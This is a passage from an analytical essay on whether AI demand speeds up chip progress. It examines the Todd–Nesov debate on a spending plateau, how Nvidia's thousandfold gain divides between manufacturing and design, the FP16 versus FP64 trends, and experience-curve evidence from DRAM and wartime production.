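Chip progress cannot be independent of large cuts in spending, since nobody would develop a new node without money, but it could be independent of small ones. If companies duplicate much of each other's work, the industry might lose a tenth of its research budget and still keep to its timetable. The equation is therefore most reliable for predicting whether a large change in spending would speed up or slow down progress, and much less reliable for predicting the exact effect of a modest change.

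### Todd and Nesov on a plateau in AI spending

An online exchange in 2025 concerned how fast chips would improve if AI spending stopped rising. In a post called *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov argued that the compute used to train AI systems would grow much more slowly once developers could no longer raise their budgets. He expected growth to fall from about 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, the rate at which he expected price-performance to keep improving. His projection therefore assumed that hardware would improve at its old pace even after spending leveled off.

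Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, thought steady hardware gains required exponentially growing research budgets. If total spending on chips levelled off, he expected the research budgets of Nvidia and other companies to level off too, and gains in hardware efficiency to "drop to near zero".

Nesov replied that he was using the trend as a concrete starting point from which to adjust a forecast, and was not claiming to be confident in it. He thought the growth of transistors per chip had mostly stopped but the trend continued in price-performance. It had always been hard to predict what would keep Moore's law going next, he argued, and it had kept going anyway. He accepted that the slowdown he forecast would be worse if price-performance also stalled.

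The equation does not support Todd's prediction that growth would fall to "near zero" in a plateau. If research had been growing at an annual rate n, just fast enough to keep progress steady, then after t years of flat research, progress would run at 1 ÷ (1 + n × t) of its old rate. With n at 7%, progress would take almost 130 years to fall to a tenth of its old rate. Todd's prediction is closer if the current pace needs much faster growth in research than the historical pace did. With n at 30%, progress would fall to a quarter of its old rate after ten years. It would fall to near zero quickly only if research itself nearly stopped.

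Growth would slow somewhat more if research budgets plateaued than if research effort did, because salaries rise. If budgets stayed flat while graduate pay rose by 3% a year, companies could afford fewer researchers each year, and growth after ten years would be about 0.16 instead of 0.21.

Still, Todd's underlying point seriously weakens Nesov's projection. At 1.4-fold a year, a 2,000-fold improvement takes about 22.5 years. If the equation with β = 0.2 applied to price-performance and research stayed flat, the improvement in that time would be only about 100-fold, and reaching 2,000-fold would take about 53 years. This is a rough illustration, since Bloom and colleagues estimated β for transistor counts, and price-performance also depends on chip design, memory and profit margins.

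Nesov's anchor is also weakest in the scenario he used it for, in which budgets stop rising. The trend survived many changes of technology, which is a good reason not to write it off whenever one method runs out. But research spending grew enormously over the same decades, so the record only shows how chips improved while budgets were rising.

Nesov's better reply was that semiconductor advances take many years, so the effects of the spending surge that began in 2022 had not yet appeared. Research that companies paid for during the boom could keep chips improving well into the 2030s, even if budgets stopped growing around 2028. He also suggested that manufacturers might learn to make chips more cheaply by producing so many of them, which would not depend on research budgets.

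Another participant in the discussion estimated that transistor density was still growing about 1.25-fold a year. Todd answered that this growth came from exponentially rising investment, and that most of this investment would in future come from spending on AI chips. He then conceded that mobile phones and other products might keep transistor research growing without AI chip spending.

Different kinds of chips share the same manufacturing technology, so one company can rely on research that others pay for. According to Nintil, Intel raised its research spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD, its competitor in processors, raised its own only 2.4-fold. Yet between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors improved about sixfold on a common speed test, and Intel's improved about 1.5-fold. TSMC made AMD's chips, so AMD could use manufacturing technology that TSMC's other customers had helped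 to pay for. AI chip designers could benefit from phone sales in the same way.

For phones to replace AI as the source of growth, however, phone makers would have to buy more chips than they do now. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, total research spending has to grow almost 7% a year faster than graduate pay to keep density doubling every two years. If AI spending levelled off, phones, computers, cars and everything else would have to fund all of that increase. That would be hard for the phone market, where most buyers are replacing a phone they already own.

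## The case that Moore's law supplies only part of the gain

A new process node gives designers more transistors, but they still have to decide how to use them. On a third view, manufacturing sets a base rate of improvement that all chips share, and demand from AI developers determines which calculations speed up most. If so, AI spending could improve AI hardware even if it didn't make new process nodes arrive any sooner.

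In *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), Lennart Heim argued that no single model explains recent hardware gains, so AI forecasters have to track chip architecture (how a chip arranges its circuits and which tasks they suit) as well as transistor counts. Moore's law is a useful guide to performance while everybody uses the same type of processor, but it doesn't account for the jump when they switch to another type, as AI researchers did when they moved from ordinary processors to GPUs.

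Heim places processors on a scale from flexible to efficient. An ordinary processor runs any program. At the other extreme, Bitcoin miners compute one fixed function, and chips designed for that function are so much more efficient that mining without them is unprofitable. AI falls in between, because no single function covers all of it. Heim thought that if developers settled on one kind of AI system, chips designed for it alone could bring gains of orders of magnitude.

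He also describes a forecast in which Moore's law supplies a small share of future progress. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra sketched how computing per dollar could grow about 144-fold within roughly 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3, or about 1.6 of the 7.2 doublings, and chip designs for deep learning would contribute a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from lower costs and prices, partly because companies could spread their research costs over longer production runs once chips changed more slowly.

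### Why AI gets its own chips

A specialised chip has to earn back its design cost before general-purpose processors catch up. Until 2003, general-purpose processors doubled in speed every 1.5 years, so a specialised chip that started out twice as fast would have lost its lead in 1.5 years, and one that started out 100 times as fast would have lost it in ten. Once general-purpose processors take 20 years to double in speed, a twofold lead lasts 20 years.

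Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that this change is splitting computing in two. Uses with enough demand move to a "fast lane" of powerful specialised processors, while the rest stay in a "slow lane" of general-purpose processors whose progress fades. Heim expected AI to be in the fast lane.

The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* quotes Thompson and Spanuth's break-even estimates. For a market of about 83,000 processors, a specialised design had to be 100 times as fast as a general-purpose chip to be worthwhile in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast in 2008–2013. Thompson and Spanuth also count the cost of rewriting software, at $11 per line of code. Users who have paid that cost have a reason not to go back to general-purpose chips.

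On this account, the slowdown in ordinary processors made specialisation worthwhile, and the size of each market determined who could afford it. Once a market is large enough to cover the cost of a specialised design, further demand adds little to the case for it. The roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 are some 240 times the market in the break-even example. Chip design has become more expensive since 2013, so the break-even point is probably higher now, but AI spending could still fall a long way before designers stopped developing AI accelerators. A smaller fall might end narrower products, such as chips that only run trained models.

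### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated how much of the improvement in the company's chips came from manufacturing. His keynote *Hardware for Deep Learning* tracks how fast a single Nvidia chip can run a trained neural network, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100 about ten years later. He attributed the gain to these factors, which the last column converts to annual rates:

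| Source of the gain | Factor over ten years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from FP32 to FP16 and 8-bit numbers | 16 | 1.32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 1.29 |
| Process nodes, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 | 1.10 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.07 |
| All together | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Complex instructions help because a processor has to fetch and decode every instruction it runs. If each instruction performs only one multiplication, most of the processor's work is this overhead. Nvidia's Tensor Cores, matrix multiplication circuits introduced in 2017, do dozens of multiplications per instruction, so the overhead per multiplication almost disappears.

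Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Dividing the thousandfold gain by the other three factors leaves a factor of 2 for sparsity. That fits the H100's specifications, which Dally gives as 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second on ordinary data and 4,000 trillion on suitably sparse data.

By this count, process nodes supplied only 1.3 of the ten doublings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* reports that Dally said smaller transistors had little impact. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, so it has some incentive to credit design.

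The trend is called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Merritt says in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that IEEE Spectrum coined the name.

### The same gain at constant precision

In the comments on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a user called romeo gives manufacturing most of the credit. Romeo writes elsewhere on the site as a co-author of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and is probably Romeo Dean, who wrote its compute forecast. Romeo estimates that, with number format and sparsity held constant, FLOP/s per square millimetre of chip has grown about 1.35-fold a year, made up of 1.25-fold from transistor density and only 1.1-fold from Nvidia's chip design.

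Much of the disagreement with Dally disappears once both estimates cover the same thing. Without number formats and sparsity, Dally's remaining factors multiply to about 31 over ten years, or 1.41-fold a year. But the two still divide the credit in opposite ways:

| Annual gain without shorter formats or sparsity | Manufacturing | Design | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dally | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.41 |
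| romeo | 1.25 | 1.1 | about 1.35 |

Density growth of 1.25-fold a year compounds to a factor of 9 over a decade, far above the factor of 2.5 that Dally attributes to process nodes. He may have counted only how much better an existing design would run on a newer node, and credited the gain from the extra transistors to the instructions that use them.

A hypothetical chip shows how much this choice matters. Suppose matrix units take up a quarter of its transistors. A new node doubles the total, and the designer uses all the additional transistors for matrix units, so the chip has five times as many. One analyst might compare the new chip with one in which every part had doubled, and would credit the node with a factor of 2 and the designer with 2.5. Another might compare it with the old design made on the new node, and would credit the node with little more than 1 and the designer with almost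 5. Both are right, because the fivefold gain needed both the new transistors and the decision to use them for matrix units, and there is no unique way to divide it between the two.

The division between number formats and instructions is uncertain too. Each halving of the number of bits doubles an H100's speed, so going from 32 bits to 8 gives a factor of 4. Dally's factor of 16 is closer to the saving in multiplier circuitry, whose size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. With a factor of 4 for formats, his remaining gain would be about 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.41-fold, and it would match romeo's total much less well.

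The estimates also measure different things. Dally uses speed per chip, which rises when chips get larger, while romeo uses speed per square millimetre. The decade Dally covers also includes the arrival of Tensor Cores, when speed rose almost sixfold between the P100 and the V100. A period without such a jump would show a smaller contribution from design.

Romeo's figures are the less well documented of the two, since the comment presents the split as an understanding and gives no calculation. The total is probably not an independent measurement, because it matches the 1.35-fold annual trend that *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025) took from Epoch AI. *Compute Forecast* applies the same reasoning to Nvidia's Rubin, which it projected would be about 2.4 times as fast in FP16 as the B200. It attributed a factor of 1.7 to the move to TSMC's 3-nanometre node, 1.2 to a larger chip and 1.1 to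 everything else. Those factors multiply to only 2.2, but the manufacturing factor is by far the largest.

Manufacturing looks less important when progress is measured in FLOP/s per dollar. According to Asterisk, transistor density at the leading edge is still growing exponentially, but density at the best available price stopped improving more than a decade ago, and cost per transistor has since risen. If that is right, new nodes fit more computing into a chip or datacenter but don't make each transistor cheaper. Gains in FLOP/s per dollar would then have to come mostly from design, number formats or lower profit margins.

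### A regression on 102 GPUs

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the trend across 102 datacenter GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Two of the four, Neil Thompson and Kenneth Flamm, had written earlier about specialisation and about Moore's law. For each measure of the chips, they fitted an exponential curve:

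**Y = α × e^(βt)**

Here Y is the measure (FP16 speed, for example), t is the year, and α and β are constants. The logarithm of Y follows a straight line with slope β, so the annual growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. For FP16 speed, β is about 0.48, which gives 62% growth a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
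| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with many FP64 units | 40.1% | 2.05 years |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with few FP64 units | 20.1% | 3.79 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | 4.6% | 15 years |

Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to 41% growth a year, and FP16 and FP32 speeds have grown faster than that. These are theoretical peak speeds, which a GPU can sustain only briefly before it overheats. They exclude the speedup from sparsity, which would shorten the FP16 doubling time to 1.27 years.

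Part of even these gains comes from shorter number formats. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 speeds for the earlier chips, and their FP16 trend therefore includes one switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Their FP32 figures from 2020 onward are Tensor Core speeds in TF32, which keeps fewer digits than ordinary FP32, and they did not distinguish between the two formats.

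Speed per dollar grew more slowly, by 41% a year in FP16 and 31% in FP32. Those rates are less certain because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its top GPUs, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave out about a third of the chips. They found much faster growth in FP16 speed than the 36% a year Epoch AI found across a wider range of hardware, partly because Epoch AI analysed Tensor Cores separately from older circuits.

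Huang's law looks inflated next to the regression. Nvidia's 2024 version compares 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 with 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024, which implies growth of 138% a year. But the first figure is for FP16 and the second for FP4 with sparsity. The shorter format accounts for a factor of about 4 and sparsity for a factor of 2, which leaves roughly a 130-fold gain in FP16, or 84% a year. The B200 also joins two large dies, so part of that gain comes from using more silicon.

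Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that AI's demand for computing is the main driver of GPU progress. Their regression cannot test this, because its only explanatory variable is time. Their data on number formats are better evidence about the effect of demand.

### FP64 and FP16 on the same chip

Simulations in physics and engineering often need FP64, while AI has little use for it. The circuits for FP64 and FP16 are on the same chip, so they are made on the same process node. If manufacturing alone determined speed, speed in the two formats would have improved at about the same rate.

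Even in GPUs with many FP64 units, FP64 speed doubled only every 2.05 years, compared with every 1.43 years for FP16. At those rates, the ratio of FP16 to FP64 speed grew by about 16% a year. The FP64 rate almost exactly matches Moore's law, as one would expect if designers had simply let FP64 circuits grow along with everything else. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the chips also became larger and used more power.

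The FP64 speed of Nvidia's top GPU each year peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. The 2025 B300 had so few FP64 units that Del Sozzo and colleagues left it out of their FP64 trend for top chips. They suggest that Nvidia used the transistors for other number formats instead because it designs these GPUs mainly for AI.

AMD's chips show that manufacturing did not prevent designers from building GPUs that were fast in FP64. In 2025 AMD's fastest datacenter GPU was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in FP64, but only 1.12 times as fast in FP16.

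FP16 speed more than doubled from the H100 to the B200 while FP64 speed fell, which is strong evidence that customers influence the direction of chip progress. Scientists who need FP64 are in Thompson and Spanuth's slow lane, even though they can buy the same chips as AI developers. Scientific fields other than AI may also need less precision than they once thought, which could partly explain the change, but AI is the obvious reason to favour FP16.

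Chip designers also responded quickly to AI. FP16 circuits arrived in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017, within five years of AlexNet and well before AI developers bought chips on a large scale. By contrast, EUV lithography, which is used to make smaller transistors, took more than 30 years to get from the first research to a product. AI demand can therefore change how chips use their transistors long before it could affect transistor size.

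The FP64 comparison cannot show how much AI demand raised the total rate of progress, because AI developers have gained partly at the expense of scientists who use FP64. Suppose FP64 units take up 10% of a chip and FP16 units take up 40%. If the designer replaces the FP64 units with FP16 units, FP16 speed rises by a quarter and FP64 speed falls to zero. The gap between the formats widens, although the number of transistors stays the same.

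The FP64 trend doesn't show what would have happened without AI either. Nvidia might have given FP64 more of each chip, in which case FP64 speed would have grown faster than it did. The comparison also misses anything that helped both formats equally. If AI money paid for a better process node, or for larger and more expensive chips, FP16 and FP64 would both have benefited, and the gap between them would not reflect that benefit.

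### Gains that run out

Shorter number formats have the clearest limit. Two more halvings would take today's 4-bit formats to one bit per number, which can't be halved again. If each halving doubled speed, as it usually has, only a factor of 4 would remain. Developers may not be able to use all of it, because shorter numbers make calculations less accurate and need extra processing to limit the errors.

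Complex instructions have diminishing returns of a different kind. If the arithmetic for one multiplication costs a, the overhead for one instruction costs h, and each instruction performs n multiplications, then:

**cost per multiplication = a + h ÷ n**

If a is 1 and h is 20, the total per multiplication is 21 when each instruction performs one multiplication. The first Tensor Cores performed 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle, and with n at 64 the total falls to about 1.3, a 16-fold improvement. Even an infinitely large instruction could reduce it only to 1, so almost all of the gain comes from the early increases in n.

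The other design gains have limits too. Nvidia's form of sparsity doubles speed only if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, and a chip that already has it cannot gain that doubling again. Nvidia's dies are already about as large as lithography machines can print. The company can join more dies together, as it did in the B200, but this adds silicon and cost along with speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they found will continue at the same rates, because many of the gains came from short-term solutions such as these.

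Specialisation may have one large step left, which is to build chips for a single type of AI system. Such a chip could bring the gains that Heim described, but it would lose much of its value if developers switched to a different type. After that step, designers would have little flexibility left to give up.

In the discussion under his post, Nesov worried about singling out "one-time" factors because much of Moore's law is probably made up of them. People notice different factors at different times, and each new one looks temporary. A forecaster in 1990 who removed every temporary gain from the trend would probably have predicted far too little progress.

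His warning applies best to gains that nobody has thought of yet, and less well to a factor with a known limit, such as the number of bits. In 1975, Moore correctly forecast a slowdown because he thought one such factor, circuit cleverness, was nearly used up.

Forecasts for the next decade depend heavily on which gains are assumed to continue. If Dally's full trend continued, a chip would become 1,000 times as fast in ten years. At constant precision and romeo's growth rate of 1.35-fold a year, speed per square millimetre would rise 20-fold over the same period. Romeo expects transistor density to grow only about 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year on average until 2045, assuming that nobody builds artificial general intelligence by then. If density were the only remaining source of progress and grew 1.15-fold a year, the ten-year gain would be 4-fold.

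### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

The density gains are also uneven across the chip. Logic circuits, which do the calculations, still shrink with each node, but SRAM (static random-access memory), which is built from transistors on the same chip and holds the data the processor needs next, barely shrinks. TSMC and Intel both claim about 38 megabits of SRAM per square millimetre for their newest nodes, TSMC's 2-nanometre and Intel's 18A, an increase of just under 20% after a long period of little improvement.

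This matters more with every node. Suppose half of a chip's area is logic and half is SRAM, and each new node halves the area of the logic but leaves the SRAM unchanged. The first node shrinks the chip to 75% of its original area, so a manufacturer can fit 1.33 times as many transistors into each square millimetre. The second shrinks it to 62.5%, which increases density by a further factor of only 1.2. SRAM now takes up 80% of the chip, so later nodes can shrink the chip only a little more.

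Designers can use less SRAM and fetch more data from HBM, but memory bandwidth is also lagging behind processing speed. Across the GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, FP16 speed grew 32.5% a year faster than off-chip memory bandwidth. A chip that has to wait for data cannot reach its peak speed, so FLOP/s can overstate the improvement. For some uses, FLOP/s can also understate the improvement. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

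Some companies have instead built AI chips around SRAM. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes a Groq chip that uses no HBM and moves data at 150 terabytes a second, roughly 15 times the rate of Nvidia's B200. Such chips avoid the HBM bottleneck, but their memory capacity depends entirely on SRAM density, the part of Moore's law that has slowed most.

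## Does progress follow time or production volume?

Chip costs might fall by some percentage every year regardless of demand, or they might fall because factories get better at making chips as they make more of them. Forecasters could ignore AI demand in the first case but not in the second. Economists have tested both ideas on dozens of products, but in most industries, most of the time, the two produce nearly identical forecasts.

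### Two rules that fit the same data

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aircraft fell as a factory built more of them. The general version, Wright's law, is that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

**cost = a × Q^(−w)**

Here Q is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how quickly cost falls. The rival rule depends only on the date:

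**cost = b × e^(−mt)**

Here t is time in years, b is the initial cost and m is the annual rate of decline. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) call this second rule Moore's law, though they apply it to products as different as beer and transistors. "The time rule" is a less confusing name because the rule describes cost, not transistor counts.

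Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two rules can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, so that Q = Q₀ × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives:

**cost = a × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)**

This is the time rule, with b equal to a × Q₀^(−w) and **m = w × g**. If an industry's output has always grown by 30% a year and its costs have always fallen by 8% a year, the fall in costs may depend on time or on output. More data of the same kind won't show which, because the two rules predict different costs only when the growth rate of output changes.

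### What a boom would do to costs

If each doubling of cumulative output lowers cost by 20%, then 2^(−w) is 0.8 and w is about 0.32. Cost then falls by about 8% a year when cumulative output grows 1.3-fold a year (1.3^(−0.32) ≈ 0.92), and by about 26% a year when it grows 2.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that newly added AI computing capacity also grows about 2.5-fold a year, though part of that growth comes from faster chips rather than more chips.

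Costs would not go from the slower decline to the faster one overnight, because Q includes everything made before the boom. Suppose annual output has grown 1.3-fold a year for decades and has reached 100 units, which makes cumulative output about 433. Annual output then starts growing 2.5-fold a year:

| Year of the boom | Annual output | Growth of cumulative output | Fall in cost | Fall in cost without the boom |
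|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 1.58-fold | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 625 | 1.91-fold | 19% | 8% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 2.19-fold | 22% | 8% |
| 4 | 3,906 | 2.36-fold | 24% | 8% |
| 5 | 9,766 | 2.44-fold | 25% | 8% |

After five years, cost has fallen to 31% of its starting level, compared with 66% without the boom. A forecaster who used the time rule would have overestimated cost by a factor of about 2.1.

### Which output counts

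Wright's law does not specify which production volume to count, and for AI hardware that choice matters more than the exact learning rate. AI accelerators use a small share of the chip industry's wafers but most of the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

If AI buyers account for a share s of everything produced so far, then without their purchases cumulative output would be smaller by that share, and cost would be (1 − s)^(−w) times as high. The shares below are hypothetical and serve only to show the range:

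| Output that drives learning | AI's share of cumulative output | Cost if AI had bought nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All wafers | 2% | 0.7% higher |
| Leading-edge wafers | 20% | 7% higher |
| HBM or advanced packaging | 80% | 68% higher |

A forecast based on Wright's law has to account for AI only if engineers learn from each component separately, rather than from every wafer. In that case, if HBM and packaging made up 60% of an accelerator's manufacturing cost and leading-edge silicon the other 40%, the accelerator would cost about 44% more without AI's purchases. Almost all of the increase would come from the memory and packaging.

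Whether progress appears to follow production volume also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose wafer output and the cost of a wafer stay flat while transistor density doubles every two years. The number of transistors produced then doubles every two years and the cost of each one halves, which fits Wright's law perfectly if the unit is the transistor. But the growth in output came entirely from higher density, which is the progress it was supposed to explain. Wafers, memory stacks or packages are therefore better units for measuring the effect of demand.

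### Forecasting technologies from their own past

Nagy and colleagues compared the two rules, along with several variants, on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. They had between 10 and 39 years of annual cost and production figures for each technology. They fitted each rule to the data from before a chosen date, then checked its forecasts against what happened next.

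Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the time rule was close behind. The time rule did somewhat worse at long horizons, but the statistical evidence against it there was borderline. Predictability varied about ten times as much across technologies as across rules.

The test also favored Wright's law, which led only narrowly, by giving it the production figures for the year being forecast. A real forecaster would have to predict those figures. Still, cumulative output seemed to carry some information of its own. A rule based only on annual output, which would capture economies of scale but no learning, did significantly worse at short horizons.

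In almost every case, cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially. When Nagy and colleagues used Sahal's formula to calculate w from the two growth rates, the result closely matched the w they got by fitting Wright's law directly. Sahal's result therefore predicts the near-tie, which is not evidence that volume has no effect.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how uneven output growth would have to be for the data to be informative. They assumed that Wright's law is true but that random shocks also move costs. The expected squared error of a forecast (in logarithms) is then approximately:

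**σ² × (τ + (τ² ÷ m) × r_f² ÷ (v + r_p²))**

In this formula, τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past annual changes in the data (not the m of the time rule), and σ² is the variance of the shocks. Cumulative output grew at an average rate r_p in the past, with variance v, and will grow at r_f in the future. If output growth never varies, v is zero, r_f equals r_p, and the error equals that of the time rule. A larger v makes the learning rate easier to estimate, but v was typically small for the 51 products studied.

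The formula also implies that AI hardware costs are much harder to forecast in a production boom, even for a forecaster who is sure that Wright's law holds. Suppose the forecaster has 20 years of data in which output grew a steady 1.3-fold a year, and wants to forecast costs over five years in which output will grow 2.5-fold a year. The part of the squared error that comes from not knowing the learning rate is then 12 times as large as it would be without the boom, and the typical forecast error is 1.8 times as large.

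Other studies disagree about which rule is better. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues cite Alberth (2008), who found Wright's law far better, and Magee and others (2016), who found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience had not grown exponentially. The Magee result favours the time rule, but that study measured experience by patents per year rather than units produced.

### How large ordinary forecast errors are

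*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested only the rule that progress follows time, so it cannot show whether production volume matters. Its estimates of how far costs usually deviate from a trend do show how large an effect of AI demand would have to be for anyone to detect it.

Farmer and Lafond (2016) modelled the cost of each of 53 improving technologies as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of cost changes by an average rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Using six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon about as the model predicted, once they allowed for the tendency of one year of fast improvement to follow another. Forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to 16 annual changes, the most they could test widely. This supports the rule that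 costs fall at a steady rate over time, because old data would be misleading if trends often changed.

Their data include transistors, whose cost fell by about 39% a year, and DRAM, whose cost fell by about 36% a year, both with a lot of volatility. Applying their formula to the full series gives a typical five-year error of a factor of 2.1 in either direction for transistors and 3.3 for DRAM. The hypothetical boom above also changed cost by a factor of 2.1 in five years, so its effect on a single product would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary run of good years, especially in DRAM.

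Neither set of forecasts applies neatly to accelerators. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, which stay the same for decades, whereas a 2016 accelerator differs from a 2025 one in number formats, memory and size. Dedicated AI hardware also has only about ten years of history. As with the 53 technologies, though, a steady past trend in accelerators would not show whether progress follows time or production volume.

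### Learning in memory-chip factories

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), the best-known study of this question in semiconductors, examines DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM stacks. Memory factories learn mainly by raising yields. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output may be defective, and with experience that can fall below 10%. This alone would cut the cost of each working chip to a ninth.

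Irwin and Klenow used quarterly prices and shipments for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model in which firms with larger shares charge higher markups. Costs fell by an average of 20% for each doubling of experience.

A firm learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip another firm made, wherever that other firm was. But the rest of the world typically made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so firms learned more in total from others' output than from their own. If learning spreads the same way in HBM production, AI developers' orders from one memory maker will also lower its rivals' costs.

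Learning mostly did not carry over to the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful carry-over in only two of the seven cases they tested, from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips and from 256-kilobit to 1-megabit chips. This limits how much demand can lower costs over the long run. If AI orders doubled the number of chips made in every generation, each generation would end up 20% cheaper than it would have been otherwise, but the gain would not compound because learning would start over with the next one. Another 20% reduction would require orders to double again.

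Production volume alone therefore cannot explain most of the long-run fall in transistor cost. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, that output would have to grow 4.7-fold every year to lower cost by 39% a year. The rest of the fall has to come from new chip generations, which Wright's original study did not cover. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design.

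The 20% figure is also less certain than it looks. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average across generations changed little, to 18%, but the estimate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1.3%, and the one for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. Estimates vary like this when time and output rise together and their effects cannot be separated. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller learning effects in DRAM after accounting for firms making several products at once.

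It is also uncertain whether production volume itself causes the learning. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that chip factories' learning curves come from deliberate work to improve yields, not incidentally from making more chips. If so, demand would still matter, because higher sales make a yield improvement worth more. But doubling output without engineers to study the defects might do little to improve yields.

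These findings apply best to HBM. They probably also apply to advanced packaging, where a defect can ruin several expensive components at once, though none of these studies measured it. They are weak evidence about transistor density, because making more chips on one node does not by itself produce the next node.

### Wartime orders as an experiment

Even a clean correlation between output and cost could be misleading, because lower costs also increase sales. The economist William Nordhaus described the problem with a simple model. Suppose factories learn nothing from experience, and costs fall by 10% a year because of outside progress. If each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.8%, the figure that Irwin and Klenow assumed for DRAM, falling prices add 18% a year to sales. If other causes add 2%, output grows by 20% a year. Costs then fall half as fast as output rises (measuring all rates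 in logarithms), and a researcher who attributed the whole fall to experience would report a learning rate of 29% per doubling, even though the true rate is zero.

To avoid this, researchers need a change in orders that falling costs did not cause. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces bought what they needed to fight, largely regardless of cost, and their orders rose steeply and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car fell more or less continuously throughout.

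The falling orders matter because ordinary fluctuations in output have little effect on the growth of cumulative output. In the wartime air force contracts, the monthly growth of output varied by about 4.7 percentage points while output was rising, but the growth of cumulative output varied by only about 0.6 points. Fluctuations in annual chip sales would likewise have little effect on the growth of cumulative chip production.

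Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer related changes in cost to changes in cumulative output, with a constant term for progress that happens regardless of output. They did this in three datasets. The learning rates below are converted from their coefficients:

| Measure of cost | Data | Cost fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the average cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
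| Total cost per unit | 523 military products, two dates each | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes that experience and time contributed in roughly similar proportions to the fall in costs. Falling costs did not cause the wartime orders, so this is stronger evidence that demand lowers costs than an ordinary correlation between output and cost. It also suggests that a 20% fall in cost per doubling overstates the effect of demand alone. At the three wartime rates, growth of 2.5-fold a year would lower costs by 18%, 5% and 9% a year respectively, in addition to any reduction that comes with time.

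The split is approximate because nobody knows how many similar products each factory had made before the war. Other plausible assumptions raise the share due to time to as much as about 70%. The contract-price result is fragile, since the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own time trend.

Some of the progress that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute to time may have happened because the government was spending so much during the war. Federal research grew very fast, but the study had no product-level data on research. Factories also acquired a great deal of new machinery. The time share measures the progress that did not follow each product's own output, not the progress that would have happened without the war.

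Most wartime factories mass-produced fixed designs, so the study is a reasonable guide to what happens when a manufacturer suddenly has to make many more of the same HBM stack or package. A new process node is a new design, so the more relevant question for nodes is whether demand pays for enough research. That question cannot be answered from a few years of wartime production.

### When the AI boom should become visible

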